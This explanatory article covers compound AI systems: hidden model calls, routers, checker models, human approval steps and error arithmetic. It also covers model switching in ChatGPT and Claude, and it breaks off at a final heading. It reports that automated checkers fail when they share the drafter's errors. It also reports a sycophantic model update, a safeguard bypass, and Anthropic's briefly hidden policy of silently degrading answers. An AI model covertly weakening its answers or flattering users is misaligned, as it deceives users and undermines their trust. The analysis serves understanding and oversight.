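# Hidden model calls and human checkpoints in AI applications

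## How one request becomes many model calls, and where a person checks

A compound AI system is an application that does a task with several interacting parts, such as model calls, a search step and ordinary software tools. A model call is one request to one AI model and the output it returns. Customer-service assistants and coding agents are commonly compound systems, in which software picks the models, combines their outputs and shows the user a single answer. Some compound systems also have human checkpoints, where the software waits for a person to approve, correct or reject something before it continues.

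Errors are hard to trace in this arrangement because a wrong answer may start in any of the parts. The user normally sees none of them, and the employee who approves the result may see only the last one.

### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's assistant that the kettle she bought last week arrived cracked and she wants her $60 back. An input filter, typically a small, cheap model, screens the message for abuse and attempts to manipulate the assistant. A router, which chooses the model for each request, classifies the message as a refund claim and selects a model to answer it. A search step uses another model call to turn her complaint into a query, then fetches her order and the shop's returns policy. A drafting model writes a reply and proposes a payment. A checking model compares the draft with the policy and either passes it or sends it back. An employee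 then looks at the proposed payment and clicks a button to approve it. The shop refunds the money, and the customer gets a friendly two-sentence reply under the assistant's name.

That comes to five model calls when everything goes well and seven when the checking model rejects the first draft. The orchestrator is the software that decides which component runs next and with what input. It may be ordinary code or a model that picks its own next step. Components can also nest. For example, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a "refund agent" among the tools another agent can call, and a refund agent makes its own model calls.

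### Why developers build systems this way

Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "compound AI system" in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab. It refers to a system that tackles a task with multiple interacting components, including repeated model calls, retrievers and external tools. Their colleagues at the data company Databricks had found that 60% of enterprise applications of language models used some form of retrieval-augmented generation (fetching documents and placing them in the model's input) and that 30% used chains of several steps. Those figures come from one vendor in early 2024, so they show only that the practice was already common then.

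"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" mainly argues that engineering can be cheaper than training. If a model solves 30% of coding-contest problems, tripling its training budget might raise that to 35%, while sampling many answers and testing each one might raise it to 80%. These numbers are illustrative, but Google's contest system AlphaCode 2 did generate up to a million candidate programs per problem and then filter them. Training also fixes what a model has learned, so information that changes, such as the status of the kettle order, has to come from a lookup, which can also ensure that a customer sees only her own orders. Filters and checks around a model give developers more control over its output than training does. Finally, a single model has one level of quality at one cost, but a shop wants to spend very little on "where is my parcel?" and can afford more on a disputed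 refund.

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the parts of an AI system as one model if a single training routine produced them all and data passes through them without stopping. The brief's example is GPT-4, which was rumoured to be eight models but could have been one if a single training process taught the network which of its eight sections to activate. By the same test, software that rewrites a user's question before the model receives it is a separate component, so a chat box with such a rewriting step is a compound system.

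### What the reply leaves out

A finished reply may not show which model ran, how many calls produced it, what instructions the software added, or what a person or program checked.

Routers exist largely to save money, which gives a company a reason to use a cheaper model whenever it thinks the customer won't notice. Zaharia and colleagues cite FrugalGPT, a research system that learns from a small set of examples which model to use for each input. It cut costs by up to 90% while matching the quality of the best single service. A fallback can also change the model by sending a request to a second one when the first is unavailable or blocked. Routing and fallbacks are legitimate engineering, but they become silent substitution when the service names one model and serves another without telling the user. ChatGPT and Claude already switch between models, as the next section describes.

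The number of calls can matter as much as the choice of model. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a score of 90.04% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, against 86.4% for GPT-4. To get Gemini's score, Google sampled 32 reasoned answers per question and used the most common one if enough of them agreed. With an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples, the kind used for GPT-4's score, Gemini scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

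Added instructions are even harder to detect from outside. The shop's drafting model receives the customer's words inside a much longer text that the shop wrote, which includes the returns policy, a required tone and perhaps an instruction to offer store credit before cash. If the shop offers the customer store credit, she can't tell whether the policy required it, the model misread the policy, or someone in marketing asked for it.

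An action described as "reviewed" may not have been checked by a person. OpenAI describes the human-review step in its agent software as a pause in which "a person or policy" can approve an action, and a policy is a piece of code. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* guide, a developer can let code approve some kinds of action without a pause, and a person can mark a tool as always approved for the rest of a run. The log may then show an approved action that nobody looked at. The review may also have been done by an automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks another model's output in place of a person.

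How much of this anyone can recover depends on their role. The provider, here the model company, develops a model or system and puts it on the market. The deployer, here the shop, uses it in its own work.

| | Customer | Shop (deployer) | Model company (provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The product's name | The model it asked for and the name that came back | The model that actually ran |
| Calls | Nothing, apart from a delay | Every call its own software made | The calls that reached its servers, but none that went to a rival |
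| Instructions | Nothing | Its own text, but no additions on the provider's side | The shop's text and its own additions |
| Checks | Whatever the reply claims | The checking model's verdict and the employee's name, if it logs them | Its own safety filters, but no decision by the shop's employee |

No column is complete. Many shops will have bought the whole assistant from a software vendor. Such a shop knows little more than its customer does unless its contract gives it access to the trace, which is the stored record of the calls, inputs and outputs behind one result.

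### How errors build up along the chain

Suppose an answer comes out right only if every step behind it goes right. If the steps fail independently and nothing later repairs a mistake, the probabilities multiply:

P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of twenty steps is right 98% of the time, all twenty are right in about 67% of runs (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). About a third of runs therefore contain at least one error, even though each step would seem reliable if tested alone. In the kettle refund, five steps come before the checking model (filter, router, query, retrieval and draft). At 98% each, they produce a correct draft about 90% of the time.

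Independence is a strong assumption. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, gives bounds that hold without it. The chain is at least as reliable as one minus the sum of the error rates, and at most as reliable as its weakest step. For the twenty steps, that range is 60% to 98%. Where a real chain falls in the range depends on whether the errors affect the same requests. If one garbled order record makes every step fail at once, the average is higher than the 67% expected under independence, but the request with that record still fails.

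The 67% also assumes no recovery, and recovery is the reason for putting in a checking model. The effect of a check is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its opposite, so that 90% becomes 9 to 1. Aksu's central lemma is Bayes' rule in this form:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong)

Suppose the checking model passes 95% of right drafts and 30% of wrong ones. The ratio is about 3.17, so the odds rise from 9 to 28.5, and the probability that a passed draft is right is 96.6%. Counting drafts gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 drafts, 900 are right and 855 of those pass, while 100 are wrong and 30 of those pass. That makes 885 passed drafts, of which 855 are right. The catch rate, the share of wrong items that a check stops, is 70%. The check also stops 45 right drafts, which go back for another attempt or to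 a person.

The pass rate for wrong drafts matters more here than the pass rate for right ones. Never rejecting a right draft would raise the result only to 96.8%, while halving the share of wrong drafts that pass, from 30% to 15%, would raise it to 98.3%. A checker that passes right and wrong drafts at the same rate has a ratio of 1 and does not improve the result.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

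The 30% is the least reliable number in that calculation. Aksu's lemma assumes that, given whether the draft is right or wrong, the checker's errors are independent of the maker's. The formula holds without this assumption if the shop measured the pass rates on its own drafting model's errors. Usually, though, the rates come from a test set of other mistakes, and then the result depends on that assumption.

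Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong drafts come from misreading one clause of the returns policy, and the checking model misreads it in the same way. It passes 95% of those 60, about the same rate as for right drafts, and still passes 30% of the other 40. Then 57 + 12 = 69 wrong drafts get through, along with the 855 right ones. Reliability after the check is 92.5%, barely above the original 90%. The catch rate has fallen from 70% to 31%, and nothing in the checking model's output would show the drop.

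A second checker does not necessarily help. With the original pass rates and independent errors, it would raise the figure from 96.6% to 98.9%. If it draws on the same policy text and repeats the first checker's verdicts, the figure stays at 96.6%. Aksu proves that, in general, checks that all depend on the same evidence cannot together beat the best single decision from that evidence.

There is good evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with 71 models and some 14,000 four-option questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.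 One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. They also tested models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to the shop's set-up. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer too.

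Newer models seem to have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on picking the better of two responses in 400 test pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The usual formula for the effective number of independent judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is that correlation, which gives 1.4 for these three. That figure describes how much statistical information the votes carry, but does not predict how often the majority is right. Here the majority was right 93% of the time, slightly better than the average judge. The experiment also compares judges with one another, while the shop needs to know how its checker's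 errors relate to its drafter's. Still, the result suggests that buying the second model from a different company may not provide an independent check.

In the same experiment, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07, so a weaker checker may add more new information than a second strong one. However, a mixed panel of eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three frontier models alone. Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of language models correlate with those of decision models, a separate kind of automated judge. The study cannot separate the possible causes, which include shared training and overly literal reading.

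A check is safer when it doesn't rely on a model's judgment. Aksu's *Maestro Order* (2026), the companion paper to *Odds Law*, recommends preferring checks that execute a specification, because their error rate does not depend on how the candidate answer was produced. The paper tests its design only in simulation, with no deployed models, but the same reasoning applies to the shop. A few lines of code can confirm that the order exists, that the customer paid $60 for it and that nobody has already refunded it, but somebody has to look at a photograph to establish that the kettle was cracked.

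### Where the person stands

A human reviewer, like any other check, has one pass rate for right outputs and another for wrong ones, so the same formula applies. Which errors the reviewer can catch depends first on where the checkpoint is.

The employee in the refund example answers an approval prompt, a checkpoint where the application needs permission to carry out one action. OpenAI recommends pausing for approval before side effects such as cancellations, edits and shell commands. The pause prevents harm only when an action would cause it. If the drafting model wrongly refuses the refund, there is no payment to approve, and the mistaken reply goes straight to the customer. To catch it, an employee would have to read replies before they are sent, which takes far more time. The approver also needs the right authority. Agno, a maker of agent software, gives the example of a user who asks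 an agent for a $10,000 refund. The user should not be the one who approves it, so the request goes to a pool of people with that authority.

Escalation requires less human review because the system handles routine cases alone and passes the rest to a person when a trigger fires. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*, OpenAI's guide recommends this for errors and for high-risk decisions such as large refunds. A trigger based on the amount is simple and hard to get around. A trigger based on the model's own confidence is weaker because it doesn't fire when the model is confidently wrong.

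In later sampling, an employee reviews some of last week's cases and marks the errors. Agno's *How to add human-in-the-loop controls to AI agents* describes a corresponding setting, in which the software logs an action for audit without blocking it. Later sampling cannot stop a payment, but it can find errors that passed every other check. A shop would also use it to obtain the pass rates that the odds formula needs. The sample has to include rejected drafts, because passed drafts alone do not show how many wrong drafts the checking model stopped. It also has to be reasonably large, because at a true error rate of 3.4%, a hundred passed replies will contain about three or four errors, too few to tell a good month from a bad one.

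*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of AWS's security guidance, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends pausing only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome. The problem is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many approval prompts. The guidance offers no measurements, but the later discussion of the coding agent Claude Code includes figures for how much people catch.

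### Pausing, waiting and resuming

A person may take a minute to answer, or may be away on holiday. The software can't keep the request open indefinitely, so it has to save its progress and resume when the answer arrives.

In OpenAI's agent software, a developer marks a tool as needing approval, such as the order-cancelling tool in the documentation's example. When the model proposes to use the tool, the software checks the rule, holds the action back, records a pending item and stops the run. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that the run then returns a saved state and a list of pending decisions, with no final answer. The application can write that state to a database and shut down. After an employee decides, the application loads the state, attaches the decision and continues. A rejection can include a message to the model so that it can try something else.

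The developer decides what the employee sees. OpenAI's sample program prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the tool's input, then prompts for yes or no. In the shop, the employee would see that the refund agent had requested a $60 payment on a certain order. That could be enough to catch a misplaced decimal point, but the employee would also need the photograph, the policy passage and the customer's original message to catch an unjustified refund. Without them, the employee's approval would add almost nothing to what the code had already confirmed.

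Resuming a paused program can also cause errors. Many developers use LangChain's LangGraph software to pause and resume programs. According to LangChain's documentation, a resumed program restarts the current step from the beginning rather than continuing from the line where it stopped, so any code before the pause in that step runs again. If a developer puts the payment before the pause in the same step, perhaps because the pause is there to confirm the wording of the reply, the customer can get her $60 twice. LangChain advises developers to place such actions after the pause, or to write them so that repeating them changes nothing.

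Information can also go out of date during the wait. LangChain tells developers to read prices, inventory and policy again after a long pause, since an employee who approves a request on Thursday could otherwise be relying on information from Monday. The software may have changed too, and OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved state so that the matching version of the code can resume from it.

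Someone also has to decide what happens if the reviewer doesn't answer. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers approvals that can stay open for months. Its sample code for an expense claim stops waiting after seven days, and another example sends a reminder after four hours and escalates to a manager after twenty-four. The default matters most, because a system that treats no answer as approval will approve requests whenever its reviewers are too busy to respond. In *Maestro Order*, Aksu's system treats a timeout or a crashed checker as a rejection.

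### Automation bias

A person who is shown a proposal may still approve it without judging it. Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before language models existed. They call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence automation bias, and they distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In one experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut off an engine. All of them did so, although they insisted in an interview that they would not respond to such an alert that way.

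People watch an aid less closely as it proves reliable, so a checking model that filters out most errors may leave the employee with the Approve button worse at spotting the rest. One study of pilots found that a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce the bias, but another study found that holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did. An employee who approves everything that arrives with a green tick has a ratio of 1 in the odds formula, so the 96.6% does not change.

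## Model switching in ChatGPT and Claude

In the refund example, an employee could check a payment before it went out. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, the user is the only person who checks the answer. It helps to know which model wrote it, because a small, fast model and a large one deserve different amounts of trust. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both switched models during conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic also briefly had a policy of weakening a model on certain subjects without telling the user.

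### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. In its system card, a report on the models' design and safety tests, OpenAI described a fast model for most questions (gpt-5-main), a slower one that reasons at length before answering (gpt-5-thinking), and a router that picked between them in real time. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, a mini version of each model took over, so four models could answer under the name GPT-5.

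OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. The first two depend on what users notice. If the router sends a tax question to the fast model and the user believes the wrong answer, she has no reason to switch models or rate the answer poorly. Only measured correctness can capture that error, and measuring it requires somebody to know the right answer.

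Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one newly trained model. After the launch, they complained about worse performance and about losing control over which model they got, and some suspected OpenAI of trying to deceive them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had presented the router as a solution to the old menu of models, which he called a "very confusing mess". In response to the complaints, OpenAI acknowledged that the routing was faulty and fixed it, raised usage limits, and brought back GPT-4o, the main earlier model, for paying users.

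These complaints are poor evidence of how often the router chose badly. Some users had treated GPT-4o as a friend or therapist and missed it, which has nothing to do with routing. William Falcon, who runs the AI company Lightning AI, told Goldman that people were upset because GPT-5 was not noticeably better than GPT-4. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, believed that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, so that the combined answer contradicted itself, but neither he nor a user who saw such a contradiction could confirm this.

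OpenAI also gave users some control over which model answered. Paying users could already select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT now offered "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. Users could now also check which model had produced an answer, if they knew to hover over the Regenerate button.

### Routing sensitive conversations

In September 2025 OpenAI also began testing a router for conversations that touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 during these conversations, which OpenAI had designed GPT-5 to handle with more care. The switch was temporary and applied to single messages. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

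OpenAI had a serious reason for switching models. In spring 2025, it had to withdraw an update that had made GPT-4o so agreeable that it endorsed users' destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. Sending a person in crisis to a more careful model is easy to defend, but The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described the measure as a response to "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered anything sensitive or emotional. One user's technical review found that harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona also triggered the switch to the stricter model, which users identified as "gpt-5-chat-safety". These findings come from users' own tests, so they don't reliably show how often the switch happens, but they fit the broad wording of Turley's statement.

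Disclosure on request is a weak safeguard because the user has to suspect a switch before she can ask about it. Someone who has chosen GPT-4o and gets a stiff reply may simply think that GPT-4o wrote an unusually poor one. Asking may also fail when the app routes each message separately, because the original model may be back by the time she asks. A truthful answer about the current model would then not tell her which model wrote the stiff reply.

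According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, to recognise distress better in an update on October 3, 2025, and it now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. ChatGPT would therefore start sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant when the user was on Auto or any model without extended reasoning. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked.

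### How ChatGPT chooses models now

In December 2025, OpenAI removed the original router for Free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, a Decoder article that relies on WIRED's reporting, states that these users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

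According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months. Their answers became more expensive, and the number of daily users fell because people preferred a quick reply to a better one. This reported reason for the rollback contradicts the usual suspicion that routers exist to save money. Removing the router saved money and pleased users, although those who preferred speed may not have known which of their quick answers were wrong.

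Paying users moved to manual selection more gradually. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced the list of model names with up to three choices: Instant, Thinking and Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. Automatic switching became an option under "Configure". It stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used Auto, according to the release note copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI continued to substitute models when users reached their limits. From March 18, paying users who ran out of GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. Later rules, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, allowed Plus and Go users 160 messages every three hours before their chats moved to a mini model.

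Answers can also get worse with no change of model. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at its Standard and Light settings, because it had found that users preferred faster responses. It also lowered the Extended setting by mistake, and restored it on February 4. Between those dates, users who chose Extended to get the most careful answers got less reasoning than before, and neither the model's name nor the setting's label showed the change.

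By autumn 2026, ChatGPT's menu showed "GPT-6" with a slider for the amount of thinking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol handles the four levels from Instant to Extra High, and a larger model, GPT-6 Astra, handles Pro. In 2025, OpenAI had planned to merge GPT-5's fast and reasoning models into one. It has largely done so for paying users, since the slider now mostly changes how long one model thinks. Free and Go users get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which also answers when they select "Think" for a harder question.

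The menu label doesn't always identify the model. GPT-6 Sol appears as "GPT-6", so a user has to read the help page to learn its full name. Users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had picked GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on it. When a user reaches a Thinking limit, ChatGPT "may continue with another available model". Subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance drop to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium, an older model at a much lower setting. A lawyer reviewing a contract would want to know where in the conversation the model changed.

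At work, the employer controls some of the model switching. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, while GPT-5.5 was current, an administrator could make Auto send employees' reasoning requests to Thinking mini, a smaller model that consumed no credits. In the late-2026 version of that document, Instant no longer moves to a higher thinking level by itself, except in workspaces with a special arrangement for medical questions. Older models may still reroute requests for safety or for personal finance features. Business accounts have a separate setting that controls whether Instant may use additional thinking automatically.

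Voice conversations still combine models. Since September 2026, ChatGPT Voice has been able to call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or reason through harder questions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*, the Hungarian edition of its release notes. Users choose the second model with the same controls as in text chat, but they hear one voice throughout.

### Two kinds of safeguard in Claude Fable 5

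On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two are versions of the same model and share its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses for particular subjects.

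Fable 5's safeguard for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry was a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. When a classifier fired in one of Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answered instead and the app told the user. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic chose a different design for requests about frontier LLM development, meaning work on building the most advanced language models. It would make Fable 5 itself less effective on these requests instead of falling back to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's examples of such work were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of machine-learning chips. Anthropic rewrote this part of the system card on June 11, so the original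 wording survives mainly in quotations. Willison reproduced the main passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

Willison's quotation lists three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that a developer adds to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adjusts a small number of the model's weights or adds a few new ones. With any of these methods, a user who asked for help with a training pipeline would still get an answer from Fable 5, but a worse one than it could have given.

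Press accounts mixed up the two designs. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 would quietly reroute requests to a lesser model, which the original system card explicitly ruled out. The development safeguard is also easy to confuse with the one against distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's outputs. Both protect Anthropic from competitors, but the development safeguard was hidden and applied to requests for engineering help, while Anthropic listed the distillation safeguard among the visible ones.

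Anthropic said it acted because it was worried about the overall pace of AI development. It feared that Claude would speed up other developers' work on equally dangerous systems that might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but they would not stop the companies most willing to break them. Anthropic also admitted it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

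It estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Within those organisations, the share of requests affected could have been much higher. If all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% of their requests would have been affected. If they sent ten times the average, the share would have been about 3%. At either rate, the safeguard could have routinely affected the daily work of a laboratory that trains models.

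### The objections and the reversal

Within hours, some researchers objected to the concealment and others to the restriction itself. Anthropic's reversal addressed only one of these objections.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, though he found them irritating. He objected to a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him, which he called "categorically misaligned AI". He asked why Anthropic had not used another classifier and a visible downgrade, and said he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. Willison objected for similar reasons to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

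In Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argued that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the view that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI said Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power without stopping AI's advance. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, suggested that scientists who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. His example goes further than the published policy, which covered frontier model development and which Anthropic expected would not affect most AI research. But because the limits were hidden, a cancer researcher could not find out whether the classifier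 had affected their work anyway.

Anthropic quickly backed down. By June 10 it had told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes an explanation from Anthropic's developer account that visible safeguards can be probed, so making them robust enough takes time. According to the account, invisible safeguards can be targeted more narrowly, and Anthropic had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags). Under the new policy, flagged requests about frontier development would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did.

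The restriction itself remained. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals, and Lambert credited the quick correction but said it did not fully repair the trust that Anthropic had broken. Anthropic also warned that the added visibility meant more harmless requests would trigger its classifiers until it improved them.

### Claude's visible fallback

Anthropic has since extended visible fallback to its Opus models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a notice explains each switch, and the response names the model that produced it. What happens next depends on the request's subject and the model the user selected.

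| Subject of the flagged request | Claude Opus 5 selected | Claude Opus 5.5 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | No fallback, with safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Frontier LLM development | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Distillation | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

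After a switch, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back, so someone who misses the notice may use that model for a long time without realizing it. The checks also cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A passage in an attached document can cause a switch even when the user's question is harmless.

The user can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and she can edit her message or send it to a less capable model herself. This turns the fallback into a human checkpoint, because no other model answers without her decision. She still cannot approve the original request.

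The default is the opposite for developers who reach Claude through its API, the interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic refuses the flagged request and returns a reason, and no second model answers unless the developer has set up a fallback, in which case the response records the switch. This default suits software that may depend on one model's particular behaviour, but developers have to check for refusals themselves. Anthropic returns the refusal with status code 200, which normally means success, and gives the reason for stopping in a separate field. A program that checks only the code could mistake a refusal for a finished answer. Developers who read the field still have to decide whether to tell their customers.

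Users also pay for some of the classifiers' mistakes. Anthropic charges for requests it stops before any output if the reason is biology, distillation or frontier development, but not if it is cybersecurity. It says it charges to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the three categories it charges for. If a fallback model then answers, Anthropic charges separately for that answer at the fallback model's rate.

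The false positives Anthropic had predicted did occur, though visibility was not the only cause. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12, after the US government imposed export controls over a reported bypass of its cybersecurity safeguards, and restored it on July 1. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. It had deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer dangerous ones. It had gone further in biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. By August it had retrained the biology classifier, and it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its own tests in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A visible safeguard can therefore start out crude and become more precise, although in this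 case it took two months.

### Whether to disclose a switch

Two arguments favour hiding a safeguard. First, if users are notified each time they trigger it, people with bad intentions can find its boundary through repeated attempts. Second, the developer then has to widen the boundary to leave a margin, which catches harmless requests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this reasoning and thinks that, judged by the system's outputs alone, the hidden design was the gentlest way to meet Anthropic's requirements, because far fewer people would have received a worse answer.

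He nevertheless rejects the design, because many more people would worry about a hidden change than would ever experience one. He would accept visible fallbacks in ten times as many cases. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's answers to technical questions are bad for ordinary reasons, and every answer the hidden safeguard affects is bad. Across all traffic, 10,000 requests would produce about 500 ordinary failures and 3 caused by the safeguard, so someone who suspected sabotage after a bad answer would be wrong more than 99% of the time. In an organisation where the safeguard affects 30% of requests, the same number of requests would produce 3,000 failures from the safeguard and 350 ordinary ones, and the same suspicion would be right about 90% of the time. Under the hidden design, users could not tell which group they were in.

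An ordinary failure and a deliberate one also call for different responses. After an ordinary bad answer, a researcher rephrases the question, adds detail or tries again. If the safeguard caused the bad answer, these efforts waste her time, and she would do better to switch to another model. She may also build a training run on the answer without noticing that it is bad. Flawed code that looks sound can do far more harm than a refusal, which delays her by a few minutes. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which a user could easily have mistaken for a malfunction. It tracked the model's apparent distress at these failures and found no increase with the version it launched.

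Hiding a safeguard also makes its error rate harder to check. Anthropic asks users to report fallbacks they consider mistaken and uses the reports to tune its classifiers, but users cannot report false positives they cannot see. The claim that invisible safeguards had very few false positives, and the estimate of 0.03%, therefore rested on Anthropic's own measurements. Thezvi notes that many people on social media confidently put the true rate much higher, but they had no way to measure it. Outsiders can sometimes detect a substituted model by testing, as the next section explains, but this takes many requests and some statistics.

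A model switch that Anthropic disclosed shows how hidden switches can harm evaluations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safety classifier fired and Opus 4.8 finished the task. If flagged tasks were no different from the rest and switching models did not affect performance, the combined score should have been about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). The actual score was 2.6 points lower. Chance may explain the gap, or Opus 4.8 may be weaker on the flagged tasks, or a model may do worse when it takes over work that another began. An evaluator who knows which trials switched models can investigate the gap, but one who doesn't would attribute the whole 84.3% to Fable 5.

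The hidden safeguard would have done the most damage to tests of whether a model can speed up AI research. Governments and independent institutes want those tests because such a capability could make AI development much faster. An evaluator with access only to Fable 5 would have given it the tasks that the safeguard targeted. The low score would have been accurate for the public product but understated the abilities of the underlying model, which Anthropic could use for its own research.

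Thezvi makes a fair objection to the critics: every AI company trains its models to avoid some subjects or handle them cautiously, and users cannot see those limits either. But this training is part of the model that everyone uses and tests, so benchmark scores include its effects. A safeguard that acts only when a classifier fires can spoil a particular customer's work without changing the benchmark score.

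Notices reveal some information to people who want to misuse a model, and a wider boundary burdens people like the biologists who spent the summer of 2026 using a less capable model. A company can limit what it reveals by telling the user that another model answered and giving the general category, without publishing the classifier's rule. Disclosure is harder in OpenAI's safety routing, because a notice in the middle of a conversation about suicide might feel like a rejection. Turley did not give that as a reason for disclosing the switch only on request, and a small label on the reply would have been less intrusive than a notice and still let the user see afterwards which model had answered.

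## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

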